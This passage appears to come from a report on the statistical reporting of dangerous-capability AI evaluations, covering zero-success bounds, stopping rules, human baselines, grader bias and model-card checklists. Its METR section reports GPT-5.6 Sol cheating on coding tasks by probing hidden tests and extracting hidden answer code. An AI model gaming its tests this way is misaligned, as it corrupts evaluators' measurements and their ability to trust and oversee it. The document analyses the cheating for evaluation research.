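Evaluators can also use the formula to plan a test. Carter and Woolson do this for small drug trials in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (2004), and warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a few patients came to no harm. An AI developer needs 59 failures in a row to rule out a success rate of 5%, and 299 to rule out 1%.

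The bound also depends on the confidence level. For a language model that fails all 16 attempts at a question, *REIN* (2026) gives an upper bound of 13.4% at 90% confidence. At 95% confidence, the bound is 17%. The bounds in the table are one-sided, with the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. A two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for 0 successes in 10 attempts extends to 31%.

A developer can't rule out success by a persistent attacker if it tests the model only as many times as the attacker would try. If a model fails all ten attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 26%. If the true rate were that high, the model would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in its next ten attempts. Likewise, after a hundred failures and no successes the bound is 3%, and a model with that success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in its next hundred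 attempts. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker who makes ten attempts has at most a 10% chance of success, the developer would need about 285 attempts without a success.

An upper bound is also a poor estimate of the expected success rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that bounds that look cautious can backfire when analysts use them in later decisions, and that it is better "to be candid than conservative". They prefer a Bayesian analysis with a prior based on what is already known, partly because supposedly neutral priors can give different estimates. After ten failures, a uniform prior gives an average success rate of 8.3%, while Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, gives 4.5%. The upper bound of 26% is still the right figure for a rule-out claim, but a forecast of how many attackers will succeed should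 not treat it as the expected rate. If the developer publishes the counts, readers can calculate whichever figure they need.

All of this assumes that the scorer recognises every success. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers who find "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If an automated grader misses one success in five, the upper bound on the success rate after 0 successes in 100 attempts rises from 3% to about 3.7%.

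The bound applies only to tasks like those in the test, attempted with the same elicitation. A model that fails a hundred times with a poor prompt may still succeed with a good one, as Project Naptime's results with GPT-4 Turbo showed.

### A hundred attempts at ten tasks

The 3% bound for 0 of 100 holds only if the attempts are independent. If the developer made ten attempts at each of ten tasks, attempts at the same task probably tend to succeed or fail together. With a within-task correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 18 independent attempts. Using 18 in the zero-success formula raises the upper bound to about 15%.

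More attempts at the same tasks would hardly help. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that if attempts at a task have a correlation of ρ, their effective number never exceeds 1/ρ. Here the limit is two effective attempts per task, or 20 in all, so even a million attempts would lower the bound only to about 14%. One attempt at each of a hundred different, independent tasks would lower it to 3%. This limit applies to estimates of the average success rate but not to pass@k, because an attacker who keeps trying may still succeed.

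The 15% is approximate, because the correlation alone doesn't determine how often a model will fail ten times in a row. If the model has no chance on some tasks and succeeds on slightly more than half of its attempts at the others, the exact bound is about 15%. If the success rates follow a smooth beta distribution with the same correlation, it is about 10%.

The developer also can't estimate the correlation from its own results when every attempt fails, because the results don't vary. Government statisticians have the same difficulty with surveys in which nobody reports a condition. Under *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017), analysts then use the actual number of people surveyed and flag the result for an official to review. An AI developer that did the same would report a bound of 3%, which is too low if the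 attempts are correlated. It would do better to take the correlation from other models' results on similar tasks, as Qiu suggests for ordinary scores, or to show the bound for several values of the correlation.

### Refusals, crashes and cheating

A developer needs rules for attempts that went wrong before it can count successes. Counting a refusal as a failure is reasonable if the claim is about how the released model behaves, but refusals provide almost no evidence about what the model is able to do. If a model refuses 40 of 100 attempts and fails the other 60, the upper bound on the success rate it is capable of is about 5%, based on 60 attempts, rather than the 3% that 100 failures would give. Even the 5% figure assumes that the refused tasks were no easier than the rest.

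An attempt that fails because a server crashed is not evidence about the model, so evaluators may fairly discard it and run it again. But if they look for faults only after surprising successes, they will discard too many successes. They can avoid this by writing the rule for discarding attempts before testing and applying the same checks to successes and failures.

Even a sensible exclusion can bias a score. In STREAM's invented report, the graders drop 7% of responses because they can't agree on a grade. They disagree most often about answers that are technically correct but unconventional. If all the dropped answers were correct, including them would raise a score of 47.3% to about 51%.

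Cheating can change a result far more. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

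METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In some attempts it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. On another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

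| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and the interval around 11.3 hours includes neither of the other estimates. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation under one rule but not for the choice of rule. Transformer notes that GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under METR's usual rule. A reader who saw only the estimate under that rule could think the ranking was settled.

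Each of the three rules has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval became so wide. In a hacking evaluation, breaking into the test environment may itself demonstrate the ability of concern, so a developer that wants to rule out that ability should not simply record a failure.

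METR published all three estimates, which lets readers see how much depended on the rule, but it considers none of them a robust measurement. It relied instead on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was unlikely to enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions. METR also noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a report should describe what the model was told.

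### Deciding when to stop

A developer can get a result with no successes by repeating an evaluation until the model fails every attempt. A model with a 26% success rate has a 5% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. If the developer runs up to ten batches of ten attempts, blaming each success on a faulty setup, it has a 40% chance of getting at least one batch with no successes. If it reports only that batch, readers will see 0 of 10 and calculate the wrong bound on the model's success rate.

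Honest developers can make a similar mistake. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model's success rate is below 5%. It makes 59 attempts and stops if all of them fail. If there is one success, it continues to 93 attempts and stops if there are no more successes. If there is a second, it continues to 124 and passes the model if there is no third. Each of these results would put the 95% upper bound below 5% if the number of attempts had been fixed in advance. But a model with a success rate of exactly 5% has about a 9% chance of passing at one of the three checks, nearly double the intended risk of error.

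Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed an upper bound on the probability that the next output contains a new kind of failure, meaning harmful or unwanted behaviour. The bound remains valid however often the developer checks it. Until the first failure appears, any failure would be new, so the bound covers all failures.

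Li and colleagues' method builds on an imaginary bet. To test whether a harmful success rate could be 5% or more, a gambler might start with one unit of money, multiply it by 1.025 after each harmless output and by 0.525 after each harmful one. If the rate really is 5% or more, the gambler's money does not grow on average, and it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The developer can therefore stop testing whenever it reaches 20 units and conclude that the rate is below 5%. With these stakes, that takes 122 harmless outputs in a row, compared with 59 if the number of attempts is fixed in advance. The full method combines bets of many sizes and allows for undiscovered failures becoming rarer as testing continues.

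The method's basic guarantee requires test inputs drawn at random from the uses the model will have after release. An extension of the method allows other selections of tasks, but it can't cover uses that the developer never samples. A developer that prefers the ordinary formula can fix the number of attempts in advance and keep to it.

### What to publish with a negative result

A reporting standard should require four details whenever a developer relies on a model's failures: the attempts per task, the exclusions, the stopping rule and the upper bound. STREAM asks for the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty, but its checklist does not mention excluded attempts, a stopping rule or a bound for zero successes. For an invented hacking test, the four entries might be:

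| Detail | Entry in the report |
|---|---|
| Attempts per task | The model made ten attempts at each of ten tasks, with the same prompt, tools and computing limit, and had no legitimate successes. |
| Exclusions | We replaced four attempts after server crashes, under a rule we wrote before testing. The model never refused. Two attempts read a hidden answer file, and we counted them as failures. Counting them as successes would give 2 of 100. |
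| Stopping rule | We chose 100 attempts before testing and did not add any. |
| Upper bound | The one-sided 95% bound is about 15%, assuming a within-task correlation of 0.5, which we took from an earlier model's results. |

A reader who doubts the assumed correlation can then recalculate the bound with a different one. If attempts at the same task always had the same outcome, the hundred attempts would count as ten independent attempts and the bound would be 26%.

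## Human comparison groups and graders

Developers often compare a model's score with a human baseline, which is the scores of a described group of people on the same or a comparable test. A threshold set at "expert level" is therefore uncertain, because a different group of experts would have produced a different threshold. For example, OpenAI wanted its TroubleshootingBench threshold to be the 80th percentile of expert scores, but it had scores from only 12 experts. If they were a random sample, there is a 7% chance (0.8 to the power of 12) that all of them scored below the true 80th percentile, so even the best score in the group is not a safe upper limit for that percentile.

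### Fifteen experts and one model

In the sample passages that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for STREAM, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% interval of 51.7% to 72.3%. The invented model averages 47.3%, with an interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. Because the intervals overlap slightly, a reader might conclude that the model could be as good as the experts. But for the true averages to meet in the overlap, the experts' average would have to be too high and the model's too low, both by nearly the full margin. It is better to calculate an interval for the difference:

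standard error of the difference = √(5.26² + 2.65²) = 5.9 points

The two numbers under the root are the standard errors of the experts' average and the model's. Each is half the width of that average's interval divided by 1.96. The gap is 14.7 points, give or take about 11.5, so its 95% interval runs from about 3 to 26. The experts are probably better on average, though perhaps by only 3 points.

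This calculation assumes that the errors in the two averages are independent. Chance in the selection of questions would affect both averages, but neither interval appears to account for it, so the result applies only to these questions.

The calculation also assumes that the experts' scores are independent. Some of the invented experts were referred by other participants, and people who trained together tend to know the same things. If the 15 came from three laboratories, with five from each and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, they would count as about eight independent experts. The interval for the gap would then run from about zero to 29 points.

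The multiplier of 1.96 is also slightly too small for so few experts and runs. If McCaslin and colleagues used it for both intervals, switching to Student's t distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from a few results, widens the interval for the gap to about 2 to 27 points.

A developer that treats the experts' average as a fixed threshold can rule out expert-level ability too easily. If the model had scored 55% with the same margin, its interval would end at 60.2%, below the experts' 62%. But the interval for the experts' lead over the model would run from about −5 to 19 points, so the model could be slightly better than the average expert.

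The average also doesn't show how much experts differ. An interval this wide from 15 people implies that individual scores have a standard deviation of about 20 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter of experts would score below the model's 47.3%. A developer worried about advice from any competent specialist, not just an average one, would need a lower threshold.

### Who took the test, and how

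The experts' scores also depend on who they were and the conditions they worked under. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the details in this table, which gives the entries from their invented example:

| Detail | Entry in the example | How it can affect the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 15 | A small group gives a noisy average |
| Qualifications | Doctorates in microbiology (6), synthetic biology (4), biochemistry (3) and virology (2) | Experts score lower outside their own field |
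| Recruitment | A company's expert network, referrals and authors of recent papers; 13 of the 15 based in the US | The group may not represent experts in general |
| Time | 8 hours allowed; 7.5 minutes per question on average | Rushed people score lower |
| Tools | Internet and basic modelling software, but no AI | Missing tools lower the score |
| Incentives | $200 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $200 for a high score | Bored people stop trying |
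| Same test as the model | All the questions, in a survey format with text boxes | A shortened test may be easier or harder |

These details let a reader check the conditions. For example, 48 questions at 7.5 minutes each take six hours, so the eight-hour limit probably gave most people enough time.

McCaslin and colleagues warn that a comparison group without enough time, tools or motivation produces an artificially low baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. An artificially high baseline is worse for safety, because a dangerous model may fall below it. A developer will get a high baseline if it recruits exceptional experts and gives them generous conditions.

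Testing novices as well would show whether the test measures expertise. If the undergraduates used for STREAM's 60% threshold took the same test as the experts, the two-point gap would suggest that a doctorate hardly helps on it.

Many of these recommendations draw on a 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and colleagues. According to McCaslin and colleagues' summary, the review found that evaluators may claim performance "above human average" without defining the expertise of the people in the comparison. Small samples often made baselines noisy, and evaluators sometimes shortened or changed the test for people to save money, which made the human scores less comparable with the model's. Wei and colleagues recommend choosing the number of participants with a power calculation, which estimates how many people a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

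Developers that can't test people sometimes ask experts to set a threshold instead. In STREAM's example, a panel of eight agrees after three rounds of consultation that scores of 45% to 65% would be moderately concerning. This consensus has no confidence interval, although another panel might have chosen different figures. The confidence interval for the hypothetical model's score includes the lower limit of 45%, so a slightly different threshold could change the conclusion.

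### Agreement between graders

Open-ended answers add another source of error because graders have to decide whether each one is right. In STREAM's example, the developer recruits five microbiologists with doctorates and trains them for two hours. Three of them grade each question independently, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the answer. Blinding stops graders from deliberately holding the model to a different standard, though they may still guess the source from the writing style.

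The share of answers on which graders agree can be misleading, because graders also agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two graders mark 100 answers right or wrong and agree on 90. If each marks about half of the answers right, chance alone would make them disagree on about 50, and alpha is 0.80. If each marks only ten right, chance would make them disagree on about 18, and alpha falls to about 0.45. The second case is common in dangerous-capability tests, where a model may fail most tasks, so graders with 90% agreement could still often disagree about which answers are right.

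McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report a measure of agreement between graders, and their example gives an alpha of 0.81. But high agreement doesn't prove that the grades are correct, because three graders who learned the same rubric may all reject the same unconventional answer, even if it would work in a laboratory.

### How a biased grader moves a score

Many developers save money by having another AI model grade the answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how such a grader's errors change a score. If a share θ of the answers is truly correct, the grader accepts correct answers with probability q₁ and rejects wrong ones with probability q₀, then on average:

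reported score = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Suppose a model answers 500 questions and gets 60% right. The grader rejects a fifth of the correct answers because their wording is unusual, and accepts 5% of the wrong ones. The reported score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 50%, with a usual error bar of ± 4.4 points, compared with ± 4.3 for perfect grading. The grading errors lower the score by ten points but barely change the error bar, and a developer with a rule-out threshold of 55% would wrongly clear the model. Using 5,000 questions would narrow the error bar without correcting the score.

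A grader that accepts wrong answers can inflate the model's score when the model rarely succeeds. Lee and colleagues give the example of a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. It would give a score of about 30% to a model that never answered correctly.

If the developer knows the grader's error rates, it can reverse the formula:

corrected score = (reported score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

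Here this is 0.45 / 0.75, which gives the true 60%. In practice the developer has to estimate the error rates by having people grade a sample of the answers, which adds uncertainty. If the sample contained 192 answers, 60% of them correct, the method would give an interval of about 51% to 69%, twice as wide as the original, and the result would no longer rule anything out. Lee and colleagues suggest grading a small pilot sample first and then choosing the rest to reduce the largest source of error, which here would mean adding mostly correct answers. Their method treats the human grades as the truth, so it can't remove an error that the human graders share.

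The sample of 192 comes from STREAM's example of good practice, in which three experts grade a random 10% of 1,920 responses. Their grades have a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the automated grader's. Rank correlation cannot detect a consistent bias, which is the most worrying kind of error. A grader that scored every answer ten points lower than the experts did would still have a perfect rank correlation with them. McCaslin and colleagues also have the automated grader score each question five times and take the median, but this reduces only random variation. A developer should publish the two error rates or, for answers with partial marks, the average difference between the automated and human grades.

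Comparisons between models need extra care because a grader may make different errors on different models' answers. McCaslin and colleagues mention research in which automated graders favoured models from their own family. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that evaluators state whether they measured the grader's errors separately for each model, and justify applying one correction to all models if they do so. Comparisons with people need the same care, since a grader that does well on a model's tidy protocols may misjudge an expert's rough notes.

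### A laboratory trial with nine successes

In human uplift studies, people's performance is the main result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a biology laboratory. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The preregistered primary outcome was completing all three core tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did.

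The intervals for this result are much more informative than the summary "no significant difference", though that summary would be true. The difference in success rates is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of −9.9 to 6.9. Their ratio is 0.79, with an interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

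Even so, the interval excludes the 21.6-point increase they had planned for, while the planned ratio of 2.1 remains possible. The trial could therefore give some reassurance to a developer that defines dangerous uplift as a large rise in percentage points, but not to one that defines it as a doubling of the success rate. The ratio is arguably the better measure if many people might try, because doubling a 6% success rate would double the number who succeed.

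Readers also need to know which outcome the researchers chose in advance. Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. In the full group of 153 people, the result for growing cells was not significant (p = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without (p = 0.025), so readers of a report that led with this result would be likely to think that AI helped. The researchers also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They label this analysis as post hoc, so readers can treat it as a lead to follow up. They also warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case, since newer models and better tools could help novices more.

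*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should aim to describe how AI changes people's behaviour, and that seeking statistical power makes little sense. One of its reasons is that nobody currently uses such studies for a "go/no-go" decision. Description is useful when few people finish. Hong and colleagues found that 21 of the 22 steps they tracked were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group, which the count of nine successes does not show. But developers do make go/no-go decisions about releases, and a developer that cites an uplift study to support one needs to state how large an effect the study could have missed.

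Reporting standards for these studies are still at an early stage. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the evaluation of advanced AI has "virtually no established standards of best practice". STREAM's first version covers benchmarks and offers only preliminary guidance on uplift studies, in an appendix that draws on interviews with people who have run them. The appendix recommends that evaluators explain how they defined a novice, what AI training participants received, whether the models had safeguards on and what the study had enough power to show. It does not explicitly ask for a primary outcome or a confidence interval, but STREAM refers evaluators to CONSORT, the medical guidelines for reporting randomised trials. Hong and colleagues say their study satisfies CONSORT.

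## Model cards and research checklists

Hong and colleagues could measure their report against CONSORT because medical researchers had already agreed on what a trial report should contain. AI developers had no equivalent when they began to publish dangerous-capability results. They borrowed from two documents used in machine-learning research, the model card and the checklist that researchers fill in when they submit a paper to a conference. Both mention uncertainty, but their designers did not have secret test questions or rule-out thresholds in mind.

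### A label for a smile detector

Commercial systems for analysing faces made a disproportionate share of their mistakes on darker-skinned women, and the public found out only after companies had put the systems to use. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, responded by proposing that developers publish a record of one or two pages with each trained model. They presented the paper at a conference in January 2019, so it often carries that date. The record has nine sections, and the last column of this table gives the nearest equivalent in a dangerous-capability report:

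| Section | What it covers | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence | Which version the evaluators tested |
| Intended use | Expected uses and users, and uses out of scope | The misuse that worries the developer |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and conditions that may change performance | Elicitation |
| Metrics | Measures, decision thresholds, uncertainty | Scores, rule-out thresholds, intervals |
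| Evaluation data | Test sets, reasons for choosing them, preparation | The tasks |
| Training data | The same details, where possible | Whether the model has seen the tasks before |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations | Results by version and elicitation |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, mitigations | Threats and safeguards |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps | Limits of the tests |

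The metrics section of a model card has three prompts that are useful for a dangerous-capability report. For the first, developers explain which performance measures they chose and why. For the second, they state any decision thresholds and explain why they chose them. In a smile detector, the threshold is the score at which the software labels a face as smiling. A threshold for dangerous capability needs the same explanation. The third prompt, "Approaches to uncertainty and variability", covers how developers calculated their figures. They might report a standard deviation or a confidence interval, with details such as "average of 5 runs". Mitchell and colleagues also want confidence intervals in the quantitative analyses "when possible".

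Their sample card for a smile detector follows this advice by giving 95% intervals and stating that they come from bootstrap resampling. The metrics entry on their other sample card, for software that detects abusive comments, does not mention uncertainty.

None of the prompts covers the number of test examples or the number of attempts at each one. The first omission does little harm to the smile detector's card, because its developers used CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs whose size readers can look up, but they couldn't do the same for a private virology test. The number of attempts hardly matters for an ordinary classifier, which gives the same answer to the same photograph every time, but it matters for language models because their answers to the same question usually vary.

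### From model cards to system cards

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it called one of the accompanying documents a system card, a name that covers the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. Mitchell and colleagues built the original model card around differences between groups of people, whereas developers of the most advanced models now build their system cards around risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. These documents often take their headings from the developer's own safety framework and can be hundreds of pages long.

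The purpose of model cards has also changed. Mitchell and colleagues meant a card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that its benefits outweighed its risks. A system card is often the main public evidence that such a review took place, so readers also use it to judge the review. They need far more detail for this than they would to choose a model such as a smile detector.

System cards can contain less information about training data than the original template. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that training data might be confidential, but still wanted basic facts about it. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues note in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) that OpenAI disclosed neither the training data nor the size of GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Without information about the training data, it is hard to tell whether a high score on a dangerous-capability test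 reflects skill or memorization.

### How often developers filled in the evaluation section

Model card templates are of little use if developers don't fill them in. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the cards on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. On 1 October 2022, 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models had a card, which is 43%, although the paper prints 44.2%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

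Liang and colleagues searched the cards for keywords that indicate each section. They found a training section in 74.3% of cards but an evaluation section in only 15.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 47.0% had an evaluation section. The share of all cards with an evaluation section was falling over time.

A topic analysis found performance figures in only 26.9% of completed evaluation sections. Multiplying this by the share of cards with a completed section suggests that only about 4% of all cards had an evaluation section with figures in it, though some developers may have put their scores elsewhere on the card or described them in words that the software missed.

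These counts predate ChatGPT and cover mostly small models. A newer study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), found evaluation metrics in more than 90 of 100 Hugging Face cards. Sampling error can't explain a jump from 15% to 90%, but a difference in method might. Liang and colleagues searched every card on the site, including those of abandoned hobby projects, for a separate evaluation section. The newer study checked whether a small selection of cards, chosen to span different kinds of model, covered evaluation at all. Neither study reports how many cards gave the number of test questions or an error bar.

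The older study suggests that more details get reported when software fills them in automatically. Environmental impact was one of the sections most often left out. Only 639 cards covered it, and in 542 of those the software that built the model had apparently written the section. Evaluation software already records how many tasks it ran, how many attempts the model made and which ones crashed. It could print this information in a standard form, so that a developer would have to delete it to leave it out.

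Liang and colleagues also tested whether a card benefits the person who writes it. They added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation and compared downloads with those of 92 similar models. Each card took an average of 40 minutes to write. Downloads then increased moderately, so developers competing for downloads have some reason to write cards. The incentive is probably weaker for dangerous-capability results, because few customers choose a model for how thoroughly it documents a biology test.

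### What conferences ask researchers to report

In 2019, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required researchers to complete a reproducibility checklist with every paper they submitted. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) describes this experiment and the problem behind it. The researcher Edward Raff had tried to reproduce results from 255 papers and succeeded with 63.5%. His success rate was 85% when the original researchers helped him and 4% when they didn't reply. Researchers who trusted their own results may have been more willing to help, but the gap also suggests that many papers left out information that the researchers still had.

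The 2019 checklist includes most of the statistical details that a reader of a dangerous-capability score would want:

- the sample size
- an explanation of any excluded data
- the exact number of evaluation runs
- a clear definition of the statistics
- "clearly defined error bars"
- an average together with a measure of variation, such as a standard deviation

Researchers could answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each item. They answered that they had clearly defined their measures or statistics for 87% of submissions, but that error bars did not apply for 36%. Theory papers explain only some of that 36%, because researchers reported describing how they ran their experiments for 89% of submissions. At least a quarter of all submissions must therefore have described experiments and also claimed that error bars did not apply.

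A later version of the list, the *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist*, extends the item on runs to cover training as well as evaluation. It also merges the last two items above into one that covers the average and variation, with error bars as an example. The merged item no longer requires a clear definition of the error bars.

Pineau and colleagues do not claim that the checklist improved the papers. Submissions with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but better researchers may write better papers and also answer "yes" more often. Only 34% of reviewers said that the answers had helped them evaluate a submission. Nobody measured how accurate the answers were, except those about code. Researchers claimed to have supplied code with about 40% of submissions, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those. Reviewers may have overlooked code in some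 of the rest.

### Error bars around what?

NeurIPS now has its own paper checklist, and its question about error bars has become more detailed. *Standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025) quotes the 2023 version, in which researchers state whether they reported error bars, for example from repeated experiments with different random seeds (the numbers that start a program's sequence of random choices), or other information about statistical significance. In 2024, NeurIPS added guidance that researchers should state "the factors of variability that the error bars are capturing". It also covers how they calculated the bars, what they assumed and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error.

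The two requests are very different. Suppose a researcher trains an image classifier, and it labels 90% of 1,000 test images correctly. The researcher then trains it four more times with different seeds, and the five versions average 90%, with individual scores of 86%, 88%, 90%, 92% and 94%. All of these are legitimate error bars:

| Error bar | Size | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval from the 1,000 images | ± 1.9 points | How this trained model's score would vary with other, similar images |
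| Standard deviation of the five scores | ± 3.2 points | How far one training run typically falls from the average |
| Standard error of the five scores | ± 1.4 points | How precisely five runs measure the average |
| 95% interval from the five scores (Student's t) | ± 3.9 points | A range for the average score of this training method |

A researcher who reported "90 ± 1.4" would satisfy a rule requiring error bars, but most readers would think the result is much more certain than it is. The newer guidance would require an explanation.

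Developers of dangerous-capability tests can't simply copy the seed example, either. Academic researchers can often retrain a small model five times, and their claim is usually about the training method, whereas a company trains its largest model once and makes a claim about that model. If the company follows the old convention and only repeats the test a few times, its error bar will leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The error bar in STREAM's sample result appears to leave this out too.

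Recht, a computer scientist, dislikes the trend. He accepts that researchers should check whether a result is stable when an algorithm involves chance, but calls the later additions "statistics creep". His complaint is partly fair for an ordinary conference paper, because other researchers will soon find out whether a new method works. It is weaker for a claim that a model can't help build a weapon, because most outsiders can't repeat the test and an error may become apparent only after someone has misused the model.

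### Transparency Reports and Audit Cards

Two broader proposals cover statistical reporting less thoroughly than these checklists. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that developers publish regular Transparency Reports based on 100 indicators, ranging from data workers' wages to the model's effects on users. Several indicators concern testing, including whether the developer evaluates the model for intentional harm, whether outsiders can reproduce those evaluations and whether third parties have done their own. But no indicator's name mentions sample size, number of attempts or error bars, so a developer could apparently satisfy the evaluation indicators by reporting only a percentage.

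The accompanying advice covers elicitation better. Bommasani and colleagues point out that when Google compared its Gemini model with GPT-4 on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, it gave Gemini 32 examples and a prompt to reason step by step, but gave GPT-4 five examples and a standard prompt. They therefore want developers to disclose the prompts and the code, because running the same benchmark with different software can change which model scores higher.

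*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the people who run the tests. Its checklist covers evaluators' expertise, access to the model, time, pay and conflicts of interest. It also covers how readers should interpret scores and what different levels of performance indicate, but not error bars or the number of tasks or attempts. For such details, the paper refers evaluators to specialised guidance, such as BetterBench for benchmarks.

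They used the template to score 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each component 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 0.86. Every report included some information on how the evaluators ran the tests, but only three earned full marks for it. Averages were much lower for access and resources (0.35) and for conflicts of interest and similar matters (0.15). Scores also varied within a single company, with four Google DeepMind documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report that disclosed and justified having no outside review would earn full marks for that component.

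This table compares the statistical items in each proposal:

| Proposal | Number of tasks | Attempts or runs | Uncertainty | What the error bar captures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards | No | Only as an example | Yes, "when possible" | In part: how the developer calculated it |
| 2019 reproducibility checklist | Yes, as sample size | Yes, evaluation runs | Yes | In part: "clearly defined" |
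| NeurIPS checklist since 2024 | No separate item | No separate item | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency Reports | Not in any indicator's name | Not in any indicator's name | Not in any indicator's name | No |
| Audit Cards | No | No | No | No |

A developer would have to combine at least two of these lists to report a dangerous-capability score well, and would still find nothing specific on stopping rules or human baselines.

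### Evidence from medicine and biology

Medical journals have used reporting checklists for much longer, so they offer better evidence on whether such lists work. One checklist, CONSORT, first appeared in 1996. Under its 2010 version, researchers should explain how they chose the sample size and any rule for stopping early. They should also give the number of people in each analysis, with reasons for exclusions, and report each main result as an effect with its precision, such as a 95% confidence interval. For yes-or-no outcomes, CONSORT recommends reporting both absolute and relative effects. The two can give different impressions, as in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, where the absolute effect was more reassuring than the relative one.

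Lucy Turner and colleagues (2012) examined CONSORT's effect in a systematic review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. They combined 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, and compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with those that did not. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of 27 measures of complete reporting. Only five of those differences were statistically significant at the strict 1% level the reviewers used, including the difference in whether researchers explained their sample size.

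Pineau and colleagues cite the review as showing that CONSORT improves reporting on 22 checklist items, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Journals chose whether to endorse CONSORT, and those that did may already have had more careful editors. The 25 favourable results are also not independent, because many came from the same trials. The review may also understate what strict enforcement would achieve, because a journal can endorse a checklist by mentioning it in its instructions to authors without enforcing it.

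A randomised trial avoids the first problem. Kaitlyn Hair and colleagues (2019) ran one with ARRIVE, a checklist for reporting animal experiments. The journal PLOS ONE randomly assigned 1,689 suitable manuscripts to two groups. It asked the researchers in one group to submit a completed ARRIVE checklist and followed its usual procedure for the other. Trained assessors then compared 332 accepted papers from the checklist group and 340 from the other group with the ARRIVE guidelines.

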